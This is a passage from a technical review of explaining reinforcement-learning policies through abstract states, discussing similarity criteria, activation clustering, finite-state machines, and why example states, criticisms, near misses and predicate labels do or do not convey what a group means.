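The last two rows are the graphs APG Gen produced with its lower and higher thresholds. In the top row, bisimulation separates states that differ only in item 2, even though item 2 is useless. This is because an agent in 0011 could waste items 3 and 4 on making item 2, while an agent in 0111 already holds item 2, so the same attempt would change nothing. The two states therefore have different futures under that action. The same reasoning then applies to earlier states: 0010 leads to 0011 and 0110 leads to 0111, so those two must also be separated, and so on until no such pair is left merged.

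A sensible agent never makes item 2, so this distinction doesn't affect what it does. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) gives a similar example in a small grid world, where each state has two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. An abstraction has to keep X, Y and the colour to preserve the expected total of every action. It can drop the colour if it only has to preserve the best action and its total, and it needs only X if it just has to preserve the best action. The colour affects the penalty for an action that changes the colour, which a good agent has no reason to take.

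Walsh and colleagues note that an agent can end up with a worse policy if it plans or learns using the loosest criterion, which groups states by the best action alone, whereas the other four criteria are safe for planning. This is a good reason for a designer to avoid the loosest criterion, but a weaker one for someone explaining a finished policy, who won't train anything on the groups. For explanation, the problem is the false loop it creates in the four-item graph.

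The definitions also need adapting, because they refer to the best policy or to all policies, while an explanation concerns the agent's own policy. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions Castro's 2020 version of bisimulation, which defines similarity relative to one fixed policy. It compares only the rewards and transitions that result when the agent follows that policy. In the four-item task, this gives the four desired groups.

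The same idea works badly in Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1 whatever the car does. All the states from which the policy needs 73 steps lead to states that need 72, so the whole set satisfies the definition, even though the car may be pushing left in some of these states and right in others. Bisimulation relative to the policy therefore groups states by value here. "The same future" means the same future rewards, and rewards this uniform carry little information about behaviour. Topin and Veloso's notion of interchangeable states compares the agent's future actions instead, which is closer to what a reader of an explanation would expect, and it would separate B from C at the first push.

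### How close is close enough?

Exact criteria are rarely usable outside toy problems. As Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out, often no two situations are identical, so an exact criterion merges nothing. Checking it may also require a complete solution of the task. They therefore allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In one version, two states may share a group if

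$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $Q^*$ is the action-value function of the best policy. They prove that an agent which plans with such groups loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value compared with the best policy.

The guarantee is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no state can be worth more than 100. The bound is then $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which is below that maximum only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. For groups based on similar rewards and transitions, the bound also grows with the number of states, so a task with 1,000 states would need an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00000005. These are worst cases, and real losses may be far smaller. The bounds also measure only lost reward, not how easily a person can understand the groups.

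Allowing a tolerance also means that similarity no longer determines the groups. Suppose three states have values of −50, −52 and −54 and the tolerance is 3. The middle state is similar to both of the others, but they are not similar to each other. An algorithm has to put the middle state in some group, and the criterion doesn't determine which. Abel lists an alternative that avoids this problem by rounding values into bins of a fixed width, but the borders between bins are arbitrary. With bins of width 10, values of −49.9 and −50.1 fall into different groups while −50.1 and −59.9 share one. The only reason two states are in different groups may therefore be the position of a border.

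### Similar features and similar activations

The criteria so far compare what the agent does or what it gains. One can also ignore the policy and compare the states' own features, as in grouping by position. This is easy to understand, but it can fail badly when a small difference matters a great deal. In Mountain Car, states A and B differ only in velocity, by 0.038. Position covers a range of 1.7 and velocity a range of 0.14, so velocity barely affects the unscaled distance between states. Rescaling the features helps, but someone then has to decide how much each should count.

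Judging similarity is even harder with images, because two almost identical screens can call for opposite actions. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for air. Surfacing refills the oxygen if the submarine has a diver on board, but otherwise the player loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether there is a diver on board.

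They suggest comparing states inside the network instead. A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from the last list. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. In a standard network of this kind, each estimate is a weighted sum of the last activations, $Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h(s) + c_a$, where $h(s)$ is the list of activations and $w_a$ and $c_a$ are fixed numbers for each action. It follows that

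$$|Q(s_1,a) - Q(s_2,a)| \le \lVert w_a \rVert \, \lVert h(s_1) - h(s_2) \rVert.$$

States with nearly equal activations must have nearly equal estimates for every action. The reverse does not hold, so activations may preserve distinctions that the estimates lose.

Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states for each of three Atari games, with 512 activations per state. They mapped the states with t-SNE, which draws points with many coordinates on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbours together. A person could then click on a point to see the game screen and a picture of the pixels that most affected the estimated value. The person could also colour the map by features extracted from the game, such as the ball's direction or the oxygen level, and look for regions where the states had something in common.

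In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, this produced a readable account of the strategy. Three clusters covered the period when the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the tunnel was open, the agent moved to other clusters, in which the ball was above or below the bricks, and did not return to digging. One odd cluster contained states in which a bug in the game let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, like states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that activations reflect how the game works as well as how the screen looks.

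The Pacman clusters grouped states by the number of bricks left to eat and the agent's location, and they showed that the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order. In Seaquest, the clusters separated high from low oxygen and states with a diver from those without. But the estimated values did not rise when a diver was available, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. The network distinguished states with a diver from those without but had not learned why the difference mattered, so a cluster does not necessarily reflect a purpose.

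These descriptions are among the richest anyone has obtained from groups of states, but much of their content came from the person interpreting the clusters and from the hand-made features. A cluster gets the label "digging the tunnel" because someone thought to measure whether a tunnel exists. If the network had relied on something nobody measured, the same procedure could have missed it. t-SNE also distorts distances, so a gap on the map may not exist in the activations.

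The team then tried to automate the work. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) describes a method that needs no manual or game-specific effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), each state gets three coordinates, two from the t-SNE map and one for its estimated value, so the grouping depends on both activations and value. In the fuller account by Zahavy and colleagues, the algorithm also uses the states just before and after each one, which tends to keep consecutive states in the same group. It tried 15 to 25 groups and chose among the results using four measures, including how well the groups reproduced the values and how predictable the moves between groups were. None of 10,000 models with random groups did better on all four.

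For Breakout, the automatic groups agreed with the manual ones and recovered most of the strategy. The automation displayed each group as the average of its screens but did not name it, so a person still had to say what the picture meant.

A small grid world in the same paper shows why the choice of coordinates matters. The agent has to fetch a ball and come back. Grouping states by location mixes the outward and return journeys, because the routes overlap, and the resulting graph makes no sense. Zahavy and colleagues fixed this by reflecting the coordinates of the return journey so that the two routes lay side by side. This worked because they already knew that the important distinction was whether the agent had the ball.

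### Groups of memories

Some agents cannot choose an action from the current screen alone, so they use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, group these memories instead of environment states.

They train two small networks that compress the memory and the current observation into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and reconstruct the originals from the codes. They insert these networks into the trained policy, so that all information has to pass through the codes. If the agent's performance drops, they retrain the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities. Running the combined network yields a finite list of memory codes and observation codes, and a table of which memory code follows which. Together these form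 a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action and the next state depends on the current state and the new observation.

Such machines are large at first, with about 380 states in Pong, a tennis-like Atari game. Koul and colleagues then applied a standard minimisation algorithm, which merges states when doing so does not change the machine's actions. This left three or four states and 10 to 12 kinds of observation, and the agent still won every point. In Bowling, the minimised machine had only one kind of observation, so the agent was playing a memorised sequence without regard to the screen, which was not obvious from watching it play.

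The method also did well on an artificial task that required different uses of memory and had a known correct answer, recovering the smallest possible machine in eleven of twelve settings. In harder games, the machines were less faithful to the original agents. The original Breakout agent scored 773, but the machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press a button to continue, and the machines never did, because this moment was so rare that the compressed codes had failed to preserve it.

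The three-state version of the Pong machine has one state per action, and the current observation alone determines which state comes next. The states are therefore just names for actions, and explaining the agent by them is circular in the way described above. A real explanation would have to interpret the ten or so kinds of observation, which nobody had done. Koul and colleagues said they had not attempted a full analysis of what the states and observations meant in any Atari game, and they left it to future work.

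In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) concluded that minimisation was the wrong place to start. They found that the screens leading into a single state of the minimised Pong or Bowling machine showed quite different situations, because the algorithm preserves the machine's logic without regard to meaning.

Blanks in the table of transitions are probably another, more specific reason. The table contains only combinations that occurred. The 380 memory codes and some 370 observation codes make about 140,000 possible combinations, but in Pong the agent mostly repeated the same fixed sequences, so nearly all of the table was blank. Both papers cite a minimisation method for incompletely specified machines, which can fill blanks in whatever way allows the most merging. If the blanks were filled this way, many of the merged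 states shared only an action and a lack of evidence against merging them.

Danesh and colleagues kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each unbranching run of states with one arrow, unrolled loops that the agent passed through only once, and merged parallel arrows. This left only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. In their Pong example, hundreds of states reduced to a single decision point, from which the agent entered one of three loops. They then looked for the parts of the screen that most affected which loop it entered, and found a tiny difference in the ball's position, which arose because the ball starts from a slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

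This seemed to have no strategic value, so they tested it by removing branches one at a time and forcing the agent down the most common path. In Pong, the score did not change. Removing every branch did not hurt performance in any of the seven Atari games they tried, so all of these agents could play from a fixed list of moves.

The first analysis of Pong suggested that the agent reacts to the screen and needs no memory, while the second suggests that it can play from memory without the screen. Both can be true because the games were deterministic and always unfolded the same way, so either source of information was enough. But someone who saw the machine from only one analysis would be misled about how the agent worked, even though that machine reproduced the agent's play perfectly.

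The results were easier to understand in control tasks with random starts. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two decision points remained, which depended on the pole's speed and angle. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, it alternated between two states to build momentum, much as the car does in its valley. For a simulated moon landing, however, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. In Atari games with added randomness, the machines split into many unconnected states. The approach works best where behaviour is repetitive, and it is unclear whether its failures elsewhere come from the method or from policies that have no compact description.

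### States that lead to one another

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by how easily the agent gets from one to another under its policy. If $f(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, they give that move a length of $-\log f(s,s')$. Adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. Their algorithm groups states that such paths connect well. It also counts, for each state $s$ and group $b$, the paths out of the group that pass through the state,

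$$C(s,b) = \sum_{s' \in b,\; s' \neq s}\;\sum_{s'' \notin b} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s \text{ lies on the most likely path from } s' \text{ to } s''\bigr],$$

and tends to assign a state to a group if many of the group's exits run through it. Finally, it picks out a few states in each group with high counts that are also far apart. Luss and colleagues call these strategic states and present them as intermediate goals.

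One example is a grid of four rooms with doors between them and a goal in one corner. The algorithm is told how the agent moves but not where the walls are, yet its four groups match the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doors. Grouping the same grid by action instead scatters each group over all four rooms. That result is hard to describe at all, whereas grouping by movement gives one that fits in a sentence (the agent heads for the door nearest the goal).

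The drawback is that a group no longer predicts the action, because the agent may go up from one part of a room and right from another. The measure also depends on how probable the steps between states are, not on how many there are. In Mountain Car, the simple policy takes the car from C to roughly E in 18 steps and to roughly D 30 steps later, so all three could reasonably be treated as parts of one swing. But every step from C to the flag has probability 1 and therefore length 0, so distance alone would give no reason to end the group anywhere.

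Luss and colleagues tested their explanations on people, using a small version of Pacman with one ghost and one pill that makes the ghost edible. They trained one agent to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost. For each explanation, participants said which agent it described or answered "unclear". Some explanations showed groups of game scenes with a strategic state highlighted. The others came from VIPER, an existing method that turns a policy into a decision tree, and showed five rules along with boards marking where Pacman, the ghost and the pill could be. Participants answered ten questions of each type after seeing one worked example of each.

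The study received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds, not all of them experts in AI. The researchers removed five that looked like accidental repeat submissions. Participants identified the agent more accurately with the strategic states than with the rules, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the other explanations. Participants also rated the strategic-state explanations higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

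This is evidence that people got more out of one display than the other, but it is weak evidence about similarity criteria because the displays differed in several ways. One showed whole scenes and pointed to a goal, while the other showed rules and regions of the board. Participants also knew both possible objectives in advance, so a single scene of Pacman chasing the ghost could reveal the answer however the states had been grouped. To measure the effect of the grouping itself, a study would have to show groups based on action and groups based on movement in the same format.

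## Why do example states not show what an abstract state means?

Whatever similarity criterion a method uses, the easiest way to present the resulting groups is to show a few member states of each, as screenshots or rows of feature values, and let the reader work out what they have in common. Bekkemoen doubts that this is enough. Examples "might not convey enough nuanced information", and readers may not see why the policy would treat the states as similar. Bekkemoen hedges both statements in the review and cites no experiment for either, but simple counting and research on image classifiers and language models give good reason to believe them.

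### How many rules fit the same examples?

Suppose a reader of the four-item production task sees two example states from a node, 0000 and 0100, and tries to guess the node's membership condition. The examples differ on item 2, so the condition can't require its presence or its absence. Both lack items 1, 3 and 4. For each of these items, the condition might require its absence or ignore it, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions fit. In general, examples that agree on $k$ yes-or-no features fit $2^k$ conditions of this kind.

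Every unfinished state lacks item 1, so requiring its absence changes nothing. That leaves four conditions that pick out different groups.

| Condition that fits 0000 and 0100 | Unfinished states it covers |
|---|---|
| No requirement | All eight |
| Lacks item 3 | 0000, 0100, 0001, 0101 |
| Lacks item 4 | 0000, 0100, 0010, 0110 |
| Lacks items 3 and 4 | 0000, 0100 |

The last two rows describe real nodes. "Lacks item 4" is the "make item 4" node in the graph with $\varepsilon = 1$, and "lacks items 3 and 4" is the corresponding node in the graph with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The same two examples would illustrate either node equally well. Yet the agent always goes on to make item 3 from the $\varepsilon = 0.5$ node, while from the $\varepsilon = 1$ node it goes on to make item 1 half the time.

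This count can understate the reader's difficulty, because it includes only conditions that join simple requirements with "and". The nodes in Topin and Veloso's graphs have that form, but a cluster of network activations need not. If any set of states could be a group, each of the other six unfinished states could be included or left out, so $2^6 = 64$ different groups would contain both examples.

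When a task has more features, random states share more of them by chance, so a reader could find a pattern in states that nobody had grouped. Take three random states from a task with 15 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A given feature has the same value in all three states with probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the states agree on 15/4 = 3.75 features on average, or about four. Four shared features fit 16 conditions, one for each subset of the four. The broadest condition covers all 32,768 states and the narrowest covers 2,048.

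States in a genuine group have more in common than unrelated states do, so more conditions could explain the group. If the true condition involves two features, three members chosen at random agree on those two and, by chance, on about three of the other 13. Any subset of these five shared features could be the condition, so 32 conditions fit the three examples.

More examples help up to a point. With $n$ random members, the expected number of chance agreements among the 13 irrelevant features is

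$$13 \times 2^{\,1-n},$$

which is 3.25 for three examples, 0.8 for five and 0.03 for ten. Ten varied examples would therefore nearly always reveal the two features that matter. But four conditions would still fit: both features, either one alone, or neither. A state that satisfies the true condition also satisfies every looser version of it. Members can show a reader that a guess is too narrow, but they can never show that it is too broad.

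Recorded examples are also less varied than random ones. If an agent happens to hold item 2 whenever it holds item 3, the two features will agree in every example, and more recordings of the same behaviour won't separate them.

APG Gen can find conditions for membership because it has much more information than a few members provide. As Topin and Veloso explain, the splits that produce a node give conditions that are necessary and sufficient for membership among the recorded states. They used tasks with 15 items to test how well these conditions identify the features that matter in a given state. With transitions from 10% of the unfinished states (about 1,600), APG Gen correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With 80% of the states, it did so 98.7% of the time. The algorithm had the value of every state it received and could compare states across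 groups, but a reader with three examples from one node has neither the values nor states from other groups.

### What the reader sees and what the policy uses

Unlike the examples so far, a screenshot may leave out the features that define the group. The usual picture of Mountain Car shows the car's position but not its velocity. States C and D from the earlier table both have the car at −0.5, so their pictures are identical, but the policy pushes left in C and right in D. A reader shown C and E as examples of the "push left" group would see the car on the valley floor in one picture and on the left slope in the other, and might conclude that the policy pushes left whenever the car is far enough from the flag. Both pictures fit this rule, but it gives the wrong action for D.

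Even when the relevant feature is visible, people may pay attention to a different one. The best evidence comes from ProtoPNet, an image classifier introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It stores patches of training images, called prototypes, and classifies a new picture by how closely parts of it match them. The paper presents this reasoning as transparent and close to how people describe their own. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues object in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) that a user who sees two matching patches still doesn't know why the network matched them. A patch from a white pelican, for example, could match because of the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape.

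They trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with ten prototypes for each. They then altered the photographs in five ways: shifting the hue, reducing the contrast, reducing the saturation, warping the shape and smoothing the texture. They tuned the alterations so that each one changed the network's internal representation by the same average amount. If $g$ is the similarity between a prototype and an image, and $\hat g_i$ is the similarity after alteration $i$, the importance of that characteristic is

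$$\phi_i = g - \hat g_i.$$

A large drop means that the match depended on that characteristic. Each prototype's overall score for a characteristic was the average drop across all the training images, with more weight on those that resembled the prototype.

Many of the scores were what a person would expect, but some were not. One prototype appeared to show webbed feet but scored high for hue and low for shape. The images from other species that matched it best shared red feet, not webbed ones. Another appeared to show a red eye, but its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. This last case may be unusual, since Nauta and colleagues also examined 93 pairs of prototypes that were very close together in the network's representation,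 and most pairs had similar scores.

The study had no participants, so "webbed feet" and "red eye" are the researchers' guesses about how people would read the patches. They also cite very small p-values to confirm that the scores agree between training and test images, although a small p-value ordinarily indicates a difference. The evidence that the two prototypes are misleading doesn't depend on that test, because the matching photographs support the scores directly.

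Examples should explain ProtoPNet relatively well, because it uses its prototypes in every decision. The example states shown beside a policy graph are selected after training and usually play no part in the policy, so if prototypes can mislead, example states probably can too.

However, more examples cleared up both misleading prototypes. The birds with red feet helped because they differed from the prototype in the feature a person would have guessed mattered. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give each prototype in their classifier several patches instead of one, so that a user can notice, for instance, that they all have the same shade of blue. Their networks were about as accurate as the originals. The extra patches help only if they differ in other ways, because if every blue patch is also striped, the user still can't tell whether the prototype stands for blue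 or for stripes.

### Patterns that change with the data

Examples can also suggest a meaning where there may be none. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the sentences that activate it most and ask what they share.

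The apparent meaning of neuron 221 depended on where the sentences came from. In Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing interpretation of the neuron.

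To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found, without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
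| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The numbers are small, especially for individual collections, but the difference from random sentences is large.

The second row is the strongest evidence against interpretation by example. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 activations, and there is no reason to think the model uses it for anything. But its top sentences seemed meaningful as often as a neuron's did. A clear pattern in the examples is therefore weak evidence that the network responds to that pattern.

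Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to geometry. The model places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest along the same direction in each one. They also list annotator error as a cause and recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

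The same could happen with abstract states built from clusters of activations, as in Zahavy and colleagues' work on Atari games. Neighbouring states will tend to look alike even if the likeness has nothing to do with the agent's choices. An equivalent of testing on several datasets would be to take examples from runs with different starting positions, or from versions of the task that the agent rarely encounters.

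The comparison has limits. The sentences that activate a neuron most are extreme cases, while example states are more often typical members of their abstract state. A policy graph also describes only the situations that one agent gets into, so if a pattern holds in all of them, an operator may reasonably rely on it until conditions change.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this problem for language models. It focuses on neurons that promote one particular next word, and argues that these are more likely to behave consistently than neurons in general. Its top examples for each neuron also come from at least two parts of a large, mixed collection of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of writing. The interpretation is stronger because one can measure a neuron's effect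 on the next word without judging what its examples look like.

### What a typical member hides

People often choose typical states as examples, but a typical state can mislead readers about what its group means. In Mountain Car, the "push right" group contains A, B and D, which are 6, 77 and 25 steps from the flag. A is the closest of the three to their average if position and velocity are scaled by their ranges. In A, the car is high on the right slope and moving fast, so a reader who saw only A could easily conclude that the group means "about to finish". The reader also couldn't tell from A, where the velocity is 0.04, that the group's boundary is at zero velocity. B, at 0.002, is almost on the boundary.

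Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical examples are rarely sufficient for this reason. They propose adding "criticisms", which are members that the typical examples represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, gives each member $x$ the score

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j),$$

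where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the members of the group, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the chosen prototypes, and $k$ measures how similar two items are. The first term is the average similarity of $x$ to the whole group, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. If the two differ greatly, the prototypes give a distorted picture of that part of the group. The method picks members whose scores are far from zero and favours a varied selection.

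The "make item 4" node with four members (0000, 0100, 0010 and 0110) shows how this works. Let the similarity of two states be 1 if they are identical and halve with every feature on which they differ, and let 0000 be the only prototype. The score of 0110 is

$$f(0110) = \frac{0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1}{4} - 0.25 \approx 0.31,$$

while 0100 and 0010 each score about 0.06, so 0110 becomes the criticism. It agrees with 0000 only on items 1 and 4. For unfinished states, just two conditions now fit, "lacks item 4" and no requirement at all, compared with four for the pair 0000 and 0100. The new pair also exposes the mixture behind the false loop in that graph, because the agent is two actions from the end in 0110 and four in 0000.

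Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, reproduces the results of a pilot study. Four men each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. In each question, they saw six groups of animals, such as different kinds of fox, and had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. The study presented the groups in four ways.

| Display | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
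|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample of images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

One participant said that criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the typical images. But the advantage of criticisms over prototypes alone is very uncertain. The study scored 72 answers across four displays, or about 18 per display, so a gap of 12.5 percentage points is roughly two answers. Jitkrittum also questions the small number of participants, and Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary.

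The results in the two lower rows may also apply to policy graphs. People who could look through at least a hundred images per group did no better than people who had a small random sample, and they took longer. If this held in general, giving readers access to every member state would not solve the problem. The task was easier than interpreting an abstract state in one respect, because the groups were kinds of animal that people already distinguish. People can also place a new photograph in the right group without knowing why a network would put it there.

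### Alike in what respect?

These difficulties reflect an old philosophical objection to similarity itself. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is almost uninformative unless one specifies in what respect. In his example, which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them and for what purpose. A spectator may compare them by shape, size and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner.

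Goodman shows that counting shared properties does not avoid the need to choose a respect in which things are alike. If belonging to any set counts as a property, every two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. For example, there are 256 possible sets of the eight unfinished states in the four-item task. 0000 and 0100 are together in 64 of these sets, and so are 0000 and 0011, although the agent is four actions from the end in 0000 and one action from it in 0011. One pair is more alike than another only once someone decides that certain properties matter more than others.

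In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made a related argument that human concepts hold together because they fit into what people know about how the world works. Shared attributes are not enough, since even plums and lawnmowers share any number of them, such as weighing less than a tonne and being unable to hear well. An observer who sees a man jump into a swimming pool with his clothes on may decide that he is drunk, because drunkenness would explain the jump even though jumping into pools is not part of the concept of drunkenness.

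Some abstract states group states that are part of the same maneuver. In Mountain Car, for example, states C and E look different and have different values, but both belong to the backward swing that the car needs to climb the hill with its weak engine. A reader who knows about the engine can see why they belong together, but the two states alone don't contain that information.

Murphy and Medin were explaining why people's categories make sense to people, but a neural network's groups may only reflect accidents of training. A reader who looks for a theory that unites a few examples may well find one, and it may have nothing to do with the policy. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even for random directions.

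Milani and colleagues are more optimistic. They see an advantage in abstract states because a reader only has to understand the similarity metric that forms the groups and the model that summarises the policy. In Goodman's terms, the metric specifies the respect in which the grouped states are similar, so a reader who knows the metric should know what the groups mean.

Example states show what an abstract state means only if the reader can apply the criterion that groups them, as well as understand it. "The policy takes the same action" is easy to understand. But a reader who knows this criterion, and has seen 0000 and 0100 as examples of "make item 4", can't tell whether 0010 belongs with them without knowing what the policy does in 0010, and the graph was supposed to explain the policy. If the criterion is value, the reader has to work out how many actions the agent needs from each state,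 which is close to solving the task. If it is the distance between two lists of 512 activations, the definition is simple, but nobody can estimate that distance by looking at two screenshots.

The claim is more plausible for criteria that use visible features. If a method groups Mountain Car states by position, a reader who knows this can sort new pictures without help, provided they also know where the borders between groups lie. The metric alone doesn't determine those borders. Milani and colleagues may also have meant only that a metric is easier to understand than a whole neural network, which is hard to dispute. They don't support the claim with an experiment. Elsewhere in the survey, they note that only 12 of the 49 papers they covered included user studies, and they urge researchers to test whether explanations are useful and accurate, as well as whether people believe they are useful.

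### When examples are enough

Some groups of states match things people can already see and name. In Luss and colleagues' grid of four rooms, two or three example squares from each group would probably be enough to show what the group means, because the groups match the rooms and the walls show where each one ends.

Examples can also work when they form part of the policy and the reader can judge the distance to them. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, trained simulated robots whose policies consist of a short list of prototype states $s_1, \dots, s_K$, each with its own action $a_i$. In a new state $s$, the policy computes a weight for each prototype and blends the actions accordingly:

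$$w_i(s) = c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}, \qquad \mu(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{w_i(s)}{1 + \sum_j w_j(s)}\, a_i.$$

The closer the state is to a prototype, the more that prototype's action counts. The number $c_i$ is a learned weight, and $\tau$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero. If two prototypes have weights of 3 and 1 and the rest are negligible, the first action contributes 60%, the second 20% and the default 20%. When the state is far from every prototype, the default dominates, so an observer can tell that the state is unfamiliar. The policy actually uses these examples, their actions and the formula to choose its average action, with random variation around it.

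The researchers could describe how the robots moved from a handful of prototypes. Three of the ten prototypes for a one-legged hopper covered most of its movement: pushing off, turning the ankle in the air and landing. Four were enough for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Still pictures were less useful than short animations that placed the robot in a prototype state and applied its action for five steps, presumably because a still doesn't show the action or its effect.

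It also mattered that the prototypes were states the robot had visited. When the researchers let training adjust them freely, some showed the robot in unnatural positions or colliding with itself, which made them impossible to relate to the way it moved.

These interpretations come from the researchers, not from a user study. Policies with few enough prototypes to inspect easily also performed worse than both neural-network methods on all seven tasks. Akrour and colleagues measured distance directly on the state's features, which they say may not suit more complex states such as images. ProtoPNet also decides by comparing inputs with stored examples, but it measures distance in coordinates that the network has learned. This probably explains why its prototypes remain ambiguous even though the classifier uses them to decide.

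For groups that a method forms after training, the most effective addition is a few non-members. Suppose the reader sees that 0000 and 0100 are members and that 0010 and 0001 are not. Then 0010 rules out "lacks item 4", 0001 rules out "lacks item 3", and either one rules out having no requirement. Only "lacks items 3 and 4" remains. Both non-members are near misses, states that fail just one part of the true condition. If a condition has $c$ parts, $c$ near misses are enough to eliminate every looser version, provided that the members vary enough to eliminate the narrower ones. In the 15-feature task, about ten members and two near misses would usually identify a two-feature condition.

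When states are lists of yes-or-no features, a program can easily generate near misses by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the state moves to another group. Near misses are harder to generate for screenshots, because removing one object from a game screen may create a situation that never occurs. The reader also has to notice what changed.

Knowledge of the task can also rule out some interpretations. A supervisor who knows the recipes and sees 0000 and 0100 under the label "make item 4" can reject "lacks item 3" and "no requirement", since both would include states in which the agent already holds item 4. But "lacks item 4" and "lacks items 3 and 4" both remain plausible, because an agent that holds only item 3 also needs to make item 4.

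This kind of reasoning also assumes that the policy is sensible. A faulty agent might try to make item 4 in every state, even when it already has one. Its "make item 4" node would then contain all eight unfinished states, and 0000 and 0100 would be accurate examples of it. An expert who inferred the rest from the recipes would describe what a competent agent does and miss the fault.

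## Can labels in ordinary words supply the meaning?

A program can describe each abstract state in words, so that readers don't have to guess its meaning from examples. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed such descriptions for robots that work alongside people. A co-worker who can read a robot's control code may still learn little from it about how the robot behaves, so Hayes and Shah built a system that answers questions about what the robot will do in a given situation, when it performs a given action, and why it did not perform some other action. The system works for both hand-written control rules and policies learned by reinforcement.

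To answer a question about when the policy takes a given action, the program gathers the recorded states in which the policy takes that action and describes them with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the cart is moving left". A person writes each predicate in advance, along with code that checks whether it is true of a state.

Describing many states at once is hard. As McCalmone and colleagues present the method, the description includes a predicate only if it holds in every state of the set. This keeps the description true of every state, but a single exception removes a predicate. If a predicate holds in 99% of the relevant states and the exceptions occur at random, the chance that it holds in all of $n$ recorded states is $0.99^n$, which is 90% for ten states, 37% for 100 and below 1% for 500. More data therefore leaves fewer predicates to report. In practice, McCalmone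 and colleagues found that the method often identified nothing the states had in common, especially with larger amounts of data.

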